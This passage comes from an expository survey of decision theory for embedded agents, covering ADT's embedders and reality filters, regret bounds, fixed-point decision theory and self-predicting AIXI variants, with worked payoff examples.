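- Spoofer uses it as one driver. The other driver is an ADT agent that believes it faces the given agent.
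- Delusion also uses it as one driver, but the other driver believes it faces an ADT agent whoever it really faces.

All three describe the real game correctly when the given agent is the ADT agent itself. Spoofer makes the best offer, because an opponent will swerve if it believes the other driver never will. Both agents therefore go straight, each as if it had moved first, and they crash.

The later post points out a mistake in this argument. The opponent inside Spoofer considers only one embedder, whereas the real opponent considers all three. If the agent kept crashing, Spoofer would keep predicting that the other driver swerves, so the reality filter would remove Spoofer.

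But the post describes another failure that can occur with only Copy and Delusion. With the payoffs above, the best strategy in Copy is to swerve at random 90% of the time, which has an expected payoff of 8.1. If an agent always used Copy, Delusion would become attractive, because going straight against a driver who swerves 90% of the time has an expected payoff of 9. Always using Delusion doesn't work either, since both agents would then go straight.

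The agent ends up using Copy 90% of the time and Delusion 10% of the time, and no trader can predict which it will use. The other driver swerves in 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of rounds, so both embedders give an expected payoff of 8.1. Both agents run the same program and so pick the same embedder, and they crash whenever they use Delusion. Their average payoff is 0.9 × 8.1, or 7.29, less than the 8 they would get by always swerving. The reality filter doesn't help, because both embedders correctly return 7.29 for the agent itself.

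An agent that plugs actions into a function can also regret its choices forever. Suppose Omega predicts which of two boxes the agent will take and puts $1,000 in the other one. One box is shiny, which makes it worth $10 even when empty. The box the agent leaves behind always looks better and is better, so the agent keeps switching and averages about $5. A program that always took the plain box would average about $500. An auction agent would at least settle on the shiny box and get $10, because it can compare the promised reward with an actual one only for the option it takes.

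The list of embedders also has to be finite. Imagine a button that gives an electric shock, and an infinite list of embedders with predictions such as "one shock, then a reward forever" and "two shocks, then a reward forever". After any number of shocks, some embedder still predicts that the next press will bring the reward. ADT chooses the embedder that predicts the best outcome, so it keeps pressing. The auction agent can consider the same infinite list of hypotheses and avoid pressing on nearly all rounds, because hypotheses lose wealth when their predictions are false and their allowances grow so slowly.

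### Conditional estimates return

The crash happens because Delusion assigns going straight a utility of 8.1, whereas the agent gets 0 when it uses Delusion and goes straight. A filter could compare the utility each embedder predicts with the agent's expected utility given that it uses that embedder. But this expected utility is a conditional estimate, so a dominant trader could again keep it low without losing money.

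*When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* therefore multiplies each discrepancy by the probability that the agent uses the embedder. If the permitted product is 0.01 and Delusion predicts 9 where the true value is 0, the agent can use Delusion on only about 0.1% of rounds. The post proves that, under certain conditions, the agent's average loss relative to an agent that picks the best strategy for the true embedder goes to zero. One condition is that the true embedder passes the filters. The post can't guarantee this when the list of embedders grows over time, which it calls the largest obstacle to a more general theorem.

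A comment on the post undercuts the result by pointing out that an ordinary logical inductor's conditional estimates are also an embedder, one that always passes both filters. Any other embedder that passes must agree with those estimates about the action the agent takes, so it can't improve on them. The commenter knew of no example where the repaired theory does better than the logical-inductor agent it was meant to replace. *Where does ADT Go Wrong?* had already suggested that whatever solves Agent Simulates Predictor might also stop the theory from working elsewhere, and that a more realistic filter would turn it back into the old agent.

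### Judging agents by their regret

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of learning agents, objects to comparing algorithms by their inner workings. She thinks we can only speculate about how an intelligent agent works, but should be able to say what it has to achieve. Her usual standard is a regret bound, a limit on how much less reward the agent gets over many rounds than the best available policy would have gotten. If no algorithm can meet a standard, failing to meet it is not a flaw in a particular agent.

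She argues that a puzzle about a single decision may not make sense unless the agent's training history is part of the problem. She also doubts that agents need to reason by formal proof. An agent could instead use a computer and learn which programs behave like parts of its environment and which are worth running. To study agents that can read each other's source code, she would pair up learners from a population for single games and show each learner its opponent's code.

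Demski accepts much of this, since an agent that thinks through many similar cases is in effect playing a repeated game. But he doesn't want a designer to have to put the agent through a long series of Newcomb problems before it can handle one. Someone who knows the rules of chess can improve by thinking, without playing more games. He is also less sure than Kosoy which kind of regret to minimise, and looks for a definition that captures the behaviour he wants to understand.

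That definition matters a great deal in Oesterheld and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, where p is the probability that the agent takes one box. One-boxing pays 1/4 + p/2, and two-boxing pays p/4 more.

| Probability of one-boxing | One-boxing pays | Two-boxing pays | Agent earns on average | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 |
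| 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The last column shows the regret normally used in bandit problems, which compares the agent's earnings with those of the better action while holding the payoffs fixed. An agent that minimises it always takes both boxes and earns a third of what it could. If we instead compare whole policies and let the payoffs depend on the policy, always taking one box has no regret and always taking both has a regret of 0.5. A defender of CDT would choose the first definition, so a regret bound doesn't settle the dispute about Newcomb's problem when the two sides disagree about which definition to use.

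### Choosing among self-fulfilling beliefs

FixDT (fixed-point decision theory) removes the separate step of choosing an action. Demski credits the idea largely to Garrabrant and Eisenstat. The agent starts with a function b that takes a probability distribution p and returns the probabilities that would be accurate if the agent believed p. The agent must adopt beliefs that remain accurate once it holds them, which means that b(p) = p. Among these fixed points, it picks the one with the highest expected utility. If b is continuous, at least one fixed point exists.

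An action is then a part of the world that responds to the agent's beliefs. Let p be the probability that the agent takes the 10, and suppose its motor takes the 10 if p is above one half and the 5 if p is below. (The change has to be very steep instead of instant to make b continuous.) The beliefs "I take the 5" and "I take the 10" are both self-fulfilling, and the agent prefers to believe it takes the 10. It never has to condition on an action it considers almost impossible.

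The difficulty is that the agent has to learn b. Suppose it averages two functions by weight, giving some weight to the true one and the rest to a false one that returns p/2, halfway between p and certainty that the agent takes the 5.

| Weight of the true function | Best fixed point | What the agent does | What it learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | p = 2/3 | Takes the 10 | The false function predicted 1/3, so it loses weight |
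| 20% | p = 0 | Takes the 5 | Nothing, since both functions predicted the 5 |

If the true function has a weight below one third, it cannot maintain any belief that favours the 10. The false function can then stop the agent from ever taking the 10 without making a wrong prediction, just as a dominant trader can.

The agent has a chance here because the motor strengthens whatever belief it is given. Other fixed points push nearby beliefs away. Suppose the number of bank runs is always 5% higher than a news channel forecasts. A forecast of zero would come true, but a channel that forecasts 100 sees 105, raises its forecast and keeps moving away from zero. Demski expects that agents can learn fixed points that attract nearby beliefs but not ones that repel them, even though a repelling one may be much better. The channel could deliberately forecast too few runs, but its viewers might notice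 and correct for it.

A commenter replied that every learner has this kind of blind spot, because nobody will ever find out whether some absurd untried ritual would bring about utopia. Demski agreed that the cases are alike, but said he would be happier with FixDT without this difficulty. He considers the auction of hypotheses perhaps the best remedy for bets that never get tested, but has no specific proposal for combining it with FixDT.

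### Agents that predict their own actions

Recent work gives AIXI, the ideal agent with unlimited computing power, beliefs about itself. The original AIXI treats its actions as inputs from outside the world it predicts. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies "joint AIXI", which predicts a single sequence of its actions and observations. When joint AIXI acts, it gives more weight to the hypotheses that made the action likely, so the action becomes evidence about the world, as in EDT.

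Wyeth and Hutter test joint AIXI in an environment much like the 5-and-10 problem, where action 1 earns a reward of 1 and action 0 earns nothing. For some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident that the reward will match the action. No computer program could produce these sequences, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would. They allow for such sequences because joint AIXI's actions are harder to compute than anything its hypotheses describe, so its behaviour may fit none of those hypotheses.

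Joint AIXI avoids this failure if it rescales its probabilities for the next symbol to add up to 1. They can otherwise add up to less, because some of the programs behind them stop producing output. The rescaled agent learns to predict every deterministic computable environment, whatever actions it takes. Whether this extends to environments that involve chance is an open problem. The theorem covers only the outcome of the action the agent actually takes, so it doesn't improve the estimate for a neglected action.

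*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* develops a more general theory. Its agents have beliefs about whole universes, each of which includes the agent's own policy. Suppose such an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma and thinks there is an 80% chance that the other player runs the same program. If the programs are the same, it considers joint cooperation and joint defection equally likely. If they differ, it considers all four combinations of moves equally likely.

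| | Chance that the other cooperates | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cooperates | 90% | 2.7 |
| The agent defects | 10% | 1.4 |

The agent cooperates. An agent that kept its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the other player would put the other player's chance of cooperating at 50% whichever action it chose itself. It would value cooperating at 1.5 and defecting at 3, so it would defect. The paper argues that the connection between the two players is not arbitrary, because a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, so a prior that favours short descriptions makes it more likely.

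The theory places two conditions on the agent's beliefs. They must leave every policy possible enough for its estimates to be defined, which the paper calls a grain of uncertainty. They must also give positive probability to the true universe, a condition called a grain of truth. The second condition is hard to meet because the true universe contains the agent, whose behaviour depends on its beliefs. If a designer adds the missing universe to the list the agent considers, the agent's best policy may change, and the true universe changes with it. The paper proves that a suitable predictor exists, one that can reason about universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor. An older solution to the same problem uses reflective oracles, imaginary devices that answer questions about programs that use the same device. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of the version of AIXI built on these oracles,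 but consider its continued assumption of unlimited computing power a serious limitation.

If the agents' beliefs contain a grain of truth, their predictions of themselves and each other converge to the truth, and their behaviour approaches what the paper calls a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent does nearly the best it can according to its own beliefs about the universe. The predictions converge only for histories that actually occur, so an agent that always takes the 5 can come to predict itself and its reward perfectly while remaining wrong about the 10. Every action it takes will still be the best one by its own beliefs.
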